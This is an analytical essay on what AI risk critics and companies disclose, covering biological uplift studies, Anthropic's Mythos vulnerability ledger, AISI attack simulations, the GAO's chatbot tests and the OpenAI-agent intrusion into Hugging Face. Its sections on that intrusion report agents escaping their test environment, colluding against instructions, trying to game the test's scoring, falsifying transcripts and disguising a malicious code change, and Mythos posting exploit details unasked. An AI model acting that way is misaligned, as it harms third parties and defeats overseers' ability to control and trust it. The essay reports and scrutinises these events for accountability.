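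Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "enough to cause harm". Suppose an attack has six steps, and a determined amateur has an even chance of managing each one. His chance of completing all six is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. Now suppose that a chatbot raises his chance to 90% on two steps that are mostly reading and planning, and gives no help with the other four:

0.9² × 0.5⁴ ≈ 5.1%

The chatbot would have more than tripled his chance of success, although he would still fail about 19 times out of 20 and the companies could truthfully say that it hadn't given him enough to succeed. Making the four laboratory steps much harder would lower his chance both with and without the chatbot but leave the ratio unchanged, so "he would probably fail anyway" doesn't refute a claim about uplift.

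This is too simple, because the steps of a real attack aren't independent. A person who needs a chatbot to understand the reading is more likely to fail in the laboratory, and an error in the instructions can ruin every later step. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, compared a virus to a Swiss watch and asked whether a do-it-yourself enthusiast could take one apart and put it back together. If some of the laboratory steps are close to impossible for an amateur, tripling the amateur's chance of success still leaves it close to zero.

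The companies may well be right about beginners. The *Times* reports that most experts still think a major biological catastrophe is unlikely, and that there have been only a few dozen fairly small biological attacks since 1970. The article doesn't mention anyone testing the instructions in the transcripts, and experts who find a plan convincing on paper can be wrong about whether it would work. The reviewers mostly expressed concern about people who already have training, and Palacios was worried about them too.

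OpenAI went further than the shared defence, however, when its spokeswoman said that one ChatGPT conversation did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". In that conversation, ChatGPT warned that the request was too easy to misuse, then largely did what Esvelt asked, using a harmless substance as the example. The spokeswoman's claim implies that people without the chatbot would have done about as well. Like the hackathon, it needs a comparison group, and the *Times* article gives no sign that OpenAI offered one.

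One criminal case gives the companies' critics some support. In August 2025 police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician accused of trying to make a lethal toxin for an Islamic State plot. A lead investigator told the *Times* that the physician had sought advice from ChatGPT and from Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI replied that, going by public reports, he had asked for information already online. The case suggests that would-be attackers are using these tools, but it doesn't show whether the tools helped, since a physician could also have used textbooks.

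### The Wall Street Journal's report on real users

Specialists had written most of the questions in the *Times* transcripts, but in July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on questions from ordinary accounts. According to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026), the report's main finding, published on 25 July, was that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make and use poisons and biological weapons, and that it had given detailed answers.

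*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the *Journal*'s sources included current and former employees of the leading AI companies. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions* adds that the reviewers found some of the answers simple enough for somebody with high-school biology to follow.

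OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the police, and no American law required it to. The company told the *Journal* that it refers cases to law enforcement when it sees a credible danger, and that most of the questions were about poisons. It also said its safeguards had become much stronger.

According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, the *Journal* also reported on a disagreement inside OpenAI. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI classed GPT-5 as high-risk because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding troubling answers after the release, but the company lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals could hinder health researchers. The concern is legitimate, and the *Journal*'s sources may have been on the losing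 side of the argument.

This evidence answers an objection to the *Times* article, that only an expert would know what to ask. But the public has even less access to the evidence. The reviewers are anonymous, and the *Journal* learned their verdict from other people. "Hundreds" counts everyone who asked, whether or not they received a correct answer or meant harm, and some may have been students, novelists or people testing the safeguards. Pearl points out that the report doesn't fully explain how OpenAI detected the questions.

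OpenAI could clear up most of this without publishing any conversations, by releasing the number of users it flagged, the share of questions that ChatGPT refused and the share of its answers that the reviewers judged accurate. The Frontier Model Forum's tiers allow for publishing main findings like these. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would make developers of the most advanced models report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents to the authorities within seven days, according to CybersecAsia. That would let the government check a company's account, even if the public couldn't.

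Companies sometimes disclose such cases themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had stopped some suspicious users, The New York Times reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Outsiders have no way of knowing how many of these users were really planning a weapon. A former Pentagon official quoted in the article, now at the Council on Strategic Risks, wanted companies to give models with this level of biological skill only to trusted researchers. Esvelt had made much the same proposal in April.

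### Scores instead of transcripts

Other researchers have moved from showing what a chatbot wrote to measuring what people can do with it.

In February 2026 Scale AI's research division and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, published a study of beginners. Those who could use AI models scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of hard questions about laboratory problems, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Leading experts in the field had averaged 22% on the portions they took. The comparison is rough, but the beginners with AI did about as well as the experts or better.

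The latest models scored between 55% and 61% on the test without any human involved. If the beginners had similar models, they lost about half of the available help, perhaps by asking poor questions or rejecting good answers. That is mildly reassuring about beginners today. It also means that a beginner who copied the model's answers would have done much better, so beginners' poor use of the models may not limit uplift for long.

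The published version of ABC-Bench, which tests AI agents on biological tasks, leaves out only one prompt. This is a much smaller omission than in Relman's story, which leaves out both the question and the product.

Written tests don't measure hands-on lab work, the difficulty that sceptics care most about. In December 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, said in a Hindustan Times article that releasing a deadly agent was not as simple as putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. A scientist also has to work out why a delicate experiment failed and what to change next time, and much of that skill comes from practice.

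### A trial in a real laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested this in what was reportedly the first randomised controlled trial of its kind in a laboratory. It recruited 153 people with very little experience of biology and gave them tasks relevant to producing a virus. It randomly assigned them to a group that could use AI models or a group that could use only the internet. The 2023 hackathon had no internet-only group.

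Four people with AI (5.2% of their group) completed the core tasks, as did five people with only the internet (6.6%). Participants who relied heavily on chatbots did no better than those who used them sparingly, and both groups said the most useful resource was YouTube. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, said the models would often quickly produce answers that "looked plausible but were wrong", which is very close to Sanderford's objection to the *Times* transcripts.

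The trial is the best public evidence that the companies' reply is right about beginners. But only nine people finished, which makes the comparison imprecise. The percentages imply groups of 77 and 76, and the usual approximation for the difference between two proportions gives:

−1.4 points ± 1.96 × √(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ −1.4 ± 7.5 points

The result is therefore compatible with AI making completion about nine percentage points less likely or about six points more likely. A six-point increase from 6.6% would nearly double the beginners' success rate. The approximation is crude with so few finishers, but any reasonable method would give a wide range. Even Nissen and Wolski's fragile estimate was based on 158 heart attacks, far more than the number of finishers here.

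The trial is also out of date, because it used models from mid-2025, and four new frontier models with better biological abilities came out during the six months Active Site took to publish. Torres said the newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong genetic sequences. A follow-up trial was due later in 2026, and by then the models will probably have improved again. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the study, thought people shouldn't dismiss the fact that any beginners at all had managed to synthesise a virus.

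A trial with beginners also can't settle how much AI helps people with scientific training, the group that most of the experts in the *Times* worried about. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* argues that the risk depends on whom the tools help most, and notes that the average American mass shooter has no particular expertise or access to resources. If AI mainly helps trained biologists, it helps far fewer people, but they are already closer to succeeding.

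Anthropic has tested this more directly. People with doctorates in biology who used its Mythos and Opus models worked much faster and wrote better protocols for complex virology experiments than colleagues who had only the internet. Every protocol still contained critical errors that would have made the experiment fail. In another test, biology experts used Mythos to plan a catastrophic biological agent, and an evaluator noted that some of the steps the model suggested would have guaranteed failure. Outsiders have to rely on the company that sells the models for these results, though it did publish findings about how much the models helped that weren't wholly reassuring.

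Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who interviewed veterans of Cold War weapons programmes, sees a paradox in the idea of uplift, because a person who needs a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad. Her point also limits what a transcript can prove. Relman or Esvelt relies on his own knowledge to judge that an answer is correct, and an attacker without that knowledge would follow good and bad instructions alike.

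A laboratory test of a real weapon would remove much of this uncertainty, but critics can't run one. The virus in the Active Site trial was benign, and nobody has publicly shown whether AI would help people make a dangerous one or produce it at scale. Making parts of a biological weapon to measure how much AI helps would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. In 2025 a Microsoft team designed 76,000 altered DNA sequences for dangerous agents to show that the screening software used by DNA companies could miss them. The team didn't make any of the sequences to test whether they worked, because it had been warned that others might interpret this as developing bioweapons.

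## What has been held back about AI and hacking?

Someone who thinks an AI model has found a flaw in a program can test it by attacking her own copy. The Microsoft team could not run an equivalent test on its DNA sequences. Once the program's developers have fixed the flaw, she can usually publish everything, including the code that exploits it. So findings about AI and hacking ought to reach the public sooner and in more detail than findings about biological weapons, and in 2026 they mostly did. But after five months Anthropic had reported only about a tenth of its model's discoveries, and OpenAI could delete passages from an outside investigation of an attack by its agents.

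### Thousands of flaws, three examples

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could beat all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests Anthropic's models for such abilities, said in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) that the model could find "tens of thousands".

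The announcement described three examples. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The third example combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine. The programs' maintainers had already fixed all three, so the descriptions could help attackers only against machines that nobody had updated.

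Anthropic gave technical details of some other repaired flaws on its research blog but could say very little about the rest. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched on the day of the announcement, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. For many of these, Anthropic published cryptographic commitments, short codes that will later prove its descriptions were written by April and not changed since, and promised to release the details once the flaws were fixed.

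It withheld the model too. About 50 organisations that build or maintain important software could use it, and everyone else had to wait. An outside critic in April therefore had neither the flaws nor the tool that found them. The three examples were real evidence, and much better than anything the public got in the case of David Relman's unnamed chatbot. But Anthropic chose them, and three examples can't establish that there were thousands. Announcing that a product is too powerful to release is also good publicity for the company, which is another reason to want the count checked.

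### How many flaws got fixed

Anthropic gave fuller numbers on 22 May in an update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic had separately used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and which often depend on volunteers. The model reported 23,019 flaws in these projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical severity.

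People then had to check them. Six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of the flaws the model rated as serious. They found that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 were as serious as the model had said. Anthropic used that last share to estimate how many serious flaws it would end up with:

6,202 × 1,094 / 1,752 ≈ 3,870

The estimate assumes that the unchecked flaws are like the checked ones. If the reviewers began with the most promising reports, the true number is lower. The update doesn't explain how they chose which reports to check first.

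Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws by then, and they had fixed 75. Anthropic said the number was low because most of the reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded, partly by a flood of poor bug reports that other people had produced with AI. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, quoted the company's public tally on the same day, which listed 1,596 flaws of all severities reported to 281 projects and 97 patched.

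Anthropic follows the usual rule of publishing a flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. It acknowledged that published flaws are therefore a "lagging indicator" of what the models can do. A developer may well have a better model by the time outsiders can examine the evidence about an earlier one.

### What outsiders could confirm

About five months after the launch, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, counted 2,736 entries in Anthropic's public ledger, out of 26,153 findings that Anthropic had claimed by then (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

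| | 22 May 2026 | About five months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws the model claimed to find | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,500 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 in the ledger, 421 on Anthropic's dashboard |

The two totals for fixed flaws don't match, and neither do the ledger's separate lists of official identifiers. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, so it may be out of date. Garrity suspects that AI helped compile it and that nobody reviewed it properly.

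He also doubted Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of the flaws it had checked were genuine, because the ledger showed more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because rejecting a bad report usually takes less time than repairing a program, so the withdrawals would tend to come first. They are also only 9% of the ledger, very close to the 8.6% that Anthropic's figure implies. But maintainers had yet to settle another 2,096 reports, so the share of genuine flaws could still prove much lower.

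Garrity's evidence about severity is harder to answer. Of the flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had a similar experience on a small scale. Of the five findings he received from Mythos, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and only one was a vulnerability.

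Other confirmation came from companies with access. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous best model. Anthropic relayed this number, but a browser maker has little reason to exaggerate how many flaws its own product had. Garrity himself thinks tools like Claude are "incredibly valuable" for finding flaws, and his complaint is about how the flaws are counted.

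The model seems to find a great many real flaws and overrate how bad they are. Critics could work this out because Anthropic published a ledger whose entries they could count, which the companies in the biology dispute never did for their chatbots' dangerous answers. Critics could not examine the other 23,000 or so findings. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models, so a critic Anthropic approves might repeat part of the search.

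### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Researchers who search for unknown flaws can't publish their evidence right away. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) avoided this problem by building its own target. It tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours.

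AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. No model had finished it before, and the next best model averaged 16 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

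AISI published the scores, the number of runs and the computing budget, and described the simulated network in more detail in a separate paper. Neither announcement describes how the model got through the steps. This omission matters little to a reader who wants to know whether AI can now carry out a long attack unaided, and an attacker learns only that one model is better than another.

With only ten runs per version, two equally good versions would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the scores need careful reading. AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", gave stronger evidence of progress. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 runs, weeks after the April version could not finish it.

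AISI also said that the attacker began with access to the network, that no defenders fought back, and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Someone who saw only the "6 out of 10" result might assume that it would.

### The victim speaks first

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were responsible and promised a technical report.

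By 29 July Hugging Face had published a 23-page account, with contributions from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) describes a reporter reading it like a "strange, stapled sci-fi novel". OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own statement the same day. In one, it said that two outside groups, METR (a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do) and Redwood Research (which works on AI safety), would assess how the models had behaved.

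OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable, unreleased research model operating with reduced safeguards. METR and Redwood published their own report the same day.

Hugging Face didn't need OpenAI's permission to publish, because the attack happened on Hugging Face's own systems. When a chatbot gives a user dangerous advice about a virus, nobody is similarly placed to publish. The developer has the conversation, the user has reason to keep quiet, and there may be no victim yet. That is largely why the public knows far more about the three days of the attack in July than about the hundreds of people who reportedly asked ChatGPT about poisons.

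### Six days inside OpenAI

Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covers six days over three visits. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, including their raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had communicated, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be looking for clues about how the hacking test was scored so they could cheat on it.

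The report would have been much poorer if the investigators had visited only once. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts that it had selected, then about 200 more. To check for gaps, the investigators later picked messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. It then invited the investigators back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. They could link 99 of 100 newly sampled messages to an agent in the set.

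This is an unusually good test of whether a company has handed over everything, since the investigators didn't have to trust OpenAI's selection of transcripts. But the test depends on the collection of messages being complete, and OpenAI supplied that collection too.

They could not look through OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask staff for data and wait for it. They also could not question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

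There was also far too much to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to repeat the attacking agents' account of events. One summarised an attacking agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change had been disguised. The investigators saw no sign that the model was lying to them but admitted that they might not have caught it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites these limits on access and staff to argue for longer reviews of this kind.

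### What the reports left out

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Its own report traces the agents' behaviour back to May, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The agents also kept compromising OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The investigators therefore didn't study how the behaviour began or ended.

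They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what they did and what they were thinking. One of the seven, which OpenAI had asked for, was whether the hacking test itself had encouraged the bad behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies would work. In late July METR had called for independent investigations to trace such causes, and acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

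The limits matter most where OpenAI defends itself. In a heading in its technical report, OpenAI states that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. METR thought one such safeguard, which OpenAI had switched off for the tests, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But METR had no mandate to check, and it didn't see OpenAI's report before publication.

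OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. According to the report, most of the redactions it explains protect intellectual property, such as details of how OpenAI trained and used the main model. OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. At least one redaction protects outsiders by removing the names of other companies' services that nobody had publicly connected to the incident. An attacker would learn little from most of the other withheld material, so calling all of it an information hazard would be misleading.

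METR stated at the top of its report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They wrote that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and editing, though they stood by their findings.

Some readers were unimpressed by the terms. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", referring to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. The commenter blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and suggested that laws might have to force companies to accept such investigations after serious incidents.

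The investigators remained free to give their own opinions. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra called the attack "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get".

### Where hacking is like biology after all

Most of this openness was possible because the problems had already been fixed. Anthropic could describe the OpenBSD flaw in April because a patch existed, and Hugging Face had locked the agents out six weeks before METR published its account of what they did. Some systems are never fixed, because a volunteer has no time to write the patch or an owner never installs it. Anthropic warned that models like Mythos make delays in installing patches riskier, because they cut the time an attacker needs to build an exploit.

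Staying silent doesn't keep a flaw secret either. Garrity found 18 flaws in the ledger that somebody had fixed before Anthropic reported them. The delay did no harm in those cases, but an attacker with a similar model could make the same discovery, and this is likely to happen more often as Anthropic's queue grows.

Patching a software flaw doesn't remove a model's general hacking skill, just as blocking one jailbreak doesn't remove its knowledge of biology. The model can still look for other flaws. Its developer can restrict who uses it and train it to refuse, but Anthropic conceded in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. An evaluator who learned how to get such a model to hack as well as it can would have much the same reason to keep quiet as a biologist with a dangerous recipe.

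Having records is a limited advantage. Hugging Face could publish because it noticed the intrusion and had its own evidence, but a smaller victim might neither notice an intrusion nor have evidence of it. OpenAI held the evidence about why the agents attacked. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR checked, in experiments on how to fool the test's scoring. METR found only small and obvious examples, but it might have missed a successful forgery.

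A model can even publish details of an exploit without its testers deciding to. Digital Watch reports that during one of Anthropic's internal tests, Mythos Preview posted details of its exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked.

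## Does withholding detail weaken public pressure?

Outside critics hold back transcripts and exploits to protect the public, but they also need the public's attention because they can rarely force an AI company to act. If the public ignores a warning without details, the company has little reason to make its product safer.

### What a critic gives up

A general warning is less vivid than a document. Newspapers could quote the tobacco companies' own memos, but headlines such as "a chatbot gave dangerous advice about a virus" have been familiar since 2023. Companies can also call a general warning unproven, as three did in April 2026 about the chats that the *New York Times* had seen. If the critic also leaves out the company's name, as David Relman had to, no company needs to reply.

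A critic who keeps saying he has seen worse may also start to sound like an alarmist. The *Times* article, as reprinted in The Star, describes Kevin Esvelt as "something of a Cassandra", after the prophetess in Greek myth whose true warnings nobody believed.

A critic doesn't have to accept all of these losses together, because she can leave out the recipe and still name the company.

### A covert test of four chatbots

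The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for the US Congress, named the products it tested but withheld the details. In the spring of 2026, its investigators secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned two chatbots a scenario about a bombing and the other two a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). Safeguards blocked some requests, but the investigators got usable help from each chatbot in less than 12 hours.

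The public report, released on 18 November, leaves out the prompts, the ways around the safeguards and the details of the plans, and it doesn't match the four chatbots to the four plans. But the GAO named every product it tested and said that all of them had failed, so no company could suggest that the problem was somebody else's.

On the day the report came out, Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, promised that one of its first hearings would be about AI risks, as Mascaro (2026) reported in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. Hassan had no attack instructions and didn't need them, because her main point was that a terrorist could get a plan in under 12 hours, and that figure was safe to publish.

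However, the hearing is weaker evidence than it looks. Hassan had asked for the audit herself, and she can call the hearing because her party won control of the Senate. The GAO also has a standing in Congress that a small research group lacks.

The companies' objections are more informative because they show where the report was vulnerable. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Anthropic complained that the GAO hadn't measured uplift because it had no comparison with people who didn't use a chatbot. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the investigation's scope. It also conceded that it had run too few trials for statistical significance. Secrecy caused neither weakness, and it didn't cause the lack of a comparison group in the 2023 hackathon.

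OpenAI's complaint had more to do with the missing details. It said the report didn't consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators had added, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). Checking this would require the transcripts, so readers of the public report have to rely on the GAO's account of its methods.

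OpenAI also reviewed 325 responses and said that three fell short of its policies, a failure rate of less than 1%. That rate is reassuring about the risk of an ordinary user stumbling on a bad answer, but much less so about an attacker, who will keep asking until he gets what he wants.

### Do people trust secrets more?

Some psychological research suggests that secrecy can make information more persuasive. Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd of the University of Colorado ran three experiments for *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014). In the first, people gave more weight to secret information than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates.

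The psychologists described the other two studies in *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, published in The New York Times. In one, people read two real government papers from 1995 that took opposite sides on whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The researchers chose at random which paper to describe as formerly classified, and most readers thought the paper with that label was more accurate and better reasoned. In the other, people read a 1978 memo about selling jets to Taiwan. Those who believed it had once been secret rated it more useful and accurate, and thought the officials who relied on it had decided more wisely.

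*Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) reports a modest difference in average quality ratings, 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information on a scale from 1 to 11.

The effect also probably does not help a critic who withholds a transcript. People in the last two experiments could read the documents, and the label changed only how they judged them. A newspaper reader who hears that Esvelt has worse chats he hasn't published has no document to judge. The research applies better to people who do see the hidden material, such as the officials who looked into the box of test tubes at the White House in 2023, who may have found the evidence more impressive than if they had read it in a magazine. The secrets in the experiments also came from government departments, which people expect to have access to good secrets.

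People's attitudes to secrecy depend on the reason for it. A survey experiment, *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, found that people generally disliked secret talks between governments. They were more willing to accept them when the talks involved sensitive information, and less willing when a government was trying to avoid criticism at home. If this carries over to AI, a critic who says exactly why she left out a pathogen's name should lose little goodwill, and less than a company that hides a test result to avoid embarrassment.

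Partial secrecy can also calm people down. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) argues, from two survey experiments, that hints from unnamed officials can raise support for military action because people take them as a sign that the policy is working. Similarly, an AI company's announcement that it has quietly stopped some suspicious users may reassure readers who don't know how many it missed.

### The virology test

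Developers have responded to scores on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions are mostly private. The test has 322 questions, many with a picture, and leaves out openly hazardous material. Leading experts averaged 22% on it.

In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (SecureBio, 2026). The model scored 52.0% and outscored every expert who had taken the test. Readers can understand that result without seeing any of the questions, and it is about a named product.

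Such scores still need careful labels. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a model called Beam, uses only the questions without pictures. It counts 279 questions in the full test, not 322, and leaves out 172 of them, so its score is based on 107. The report warns readers not to treat this as a score on the whole test, and says that the test measures knowledge, not whether a model could help somebody through an entire attack. A reader who compared Beam's score with the 52% could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

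Hindustan Times says such results influenced decisions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to tighten their biological safeguards. The companies' own documents only partly support this.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections that it calls AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) attributes the decision to better results on its evaluations, which meant the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. Anthropic's public case included the virology test, with a chart showing that Claude's scores rose from below the experts' level to well above it within a year.

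SecureBio's test was one of many, though. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) lists about ten kinds of biological test, including "multimodal virology", which is almost certainly SecureBio's. In another, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and the people with Claude scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. That trial directly measured how much Claude helped people, so it probably influenced Anthropic's decision more than SecureBio's test did. When Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the decision to TIME for *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, he also talked about how well the model advised novices.

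The link is weaker at OpenAI, which added similar protections when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it was being cautious and had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI cited no particular test. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* points out that the model performed much like earlier ones such as o3, which suggests that something besides scores had changed.

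OpenAI may well have run the virology test anyway. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that it was one of the three most common benchmarks in developers' biological evaluations. TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes an Anthropic document that says the major developers share the test through the Frontier Model Forum.

The virology test therefore shows that, with little public involvement, private questions can influence a company that can inspect them and has already promised to act when a model becomes too capable.

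### What followed the April 2026 reports

The *Times* investigation would be a good test of public pressure, because it was prominent and careful and left out the worst material. Several things that critics wanted happened afterwards, but there is little sign that the article caused them.

Most of the changes to the models came before the newspaper article. The unnamed company in Relman's account, Anthropic and Google had already changed their products, and the first two seem to have acted on what an expert had told them or on their own testing. Esvelt, who has advised both Anthropic and OpenAI, said that companies can't fix a problem when no expert has warned them about it. That supports reporting problems privately, but it doesn't show that a newspaper article adds much.

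In early June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft AI signed a letter asking Congress to make DNA sellers screen their orders. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, mentions the *Times* report as background. But two think tanks organised the letter to support a bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had introduced in February. The *Times* report came out two months later, so it can't have inspired the bill, though it may have made the letter more timely.

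President Trump also signed an executive order on 2 June that asked companies to submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about it in August. They complained that the government was restricting access to models in an "ad hoc and unpredictable" way and asked for clearer rules. They didn't base the request on chatbots and viruses.

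The GAO's audit is closer to the subject of the article, but it began in December 2025.

In September, a coalition of campaign groups including Public Citizen wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for binding safety standards and independent testing. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), cites whistleblowers' accounts and the summer's incidents with AI agents as reasons for urgency. It doesn't mention the biology transcripts, although they would have supported its argument.

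The effect of other press reports is easier to trace. In July 2026 Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published letters to chatbot companies about risks to older people. Their footnotes cite a 2025 Reuters test in which reporters asked major chatbots to help write a phishing scam. Reuters could describe that test in some detail because most people already know what a scam email looks like.

The July attack on Hugging Face had an even more direct effect. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI and named the attack as the reason. Senator Chris Van Hollen cited it the same day when he asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*.

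Public detail alone doesn't explain why Hugging Face got results. That attack had happened, and OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, whereas the *Times* transcripts described attacks that nobody had carried out. A complete transcript from Esvelt would not have changed that. The missing references make it hard to credit the *Times* investigation with any particular bill, hearing or change to a model. They don't prove that it had no effect, because politicians can respond to an article without citing it.

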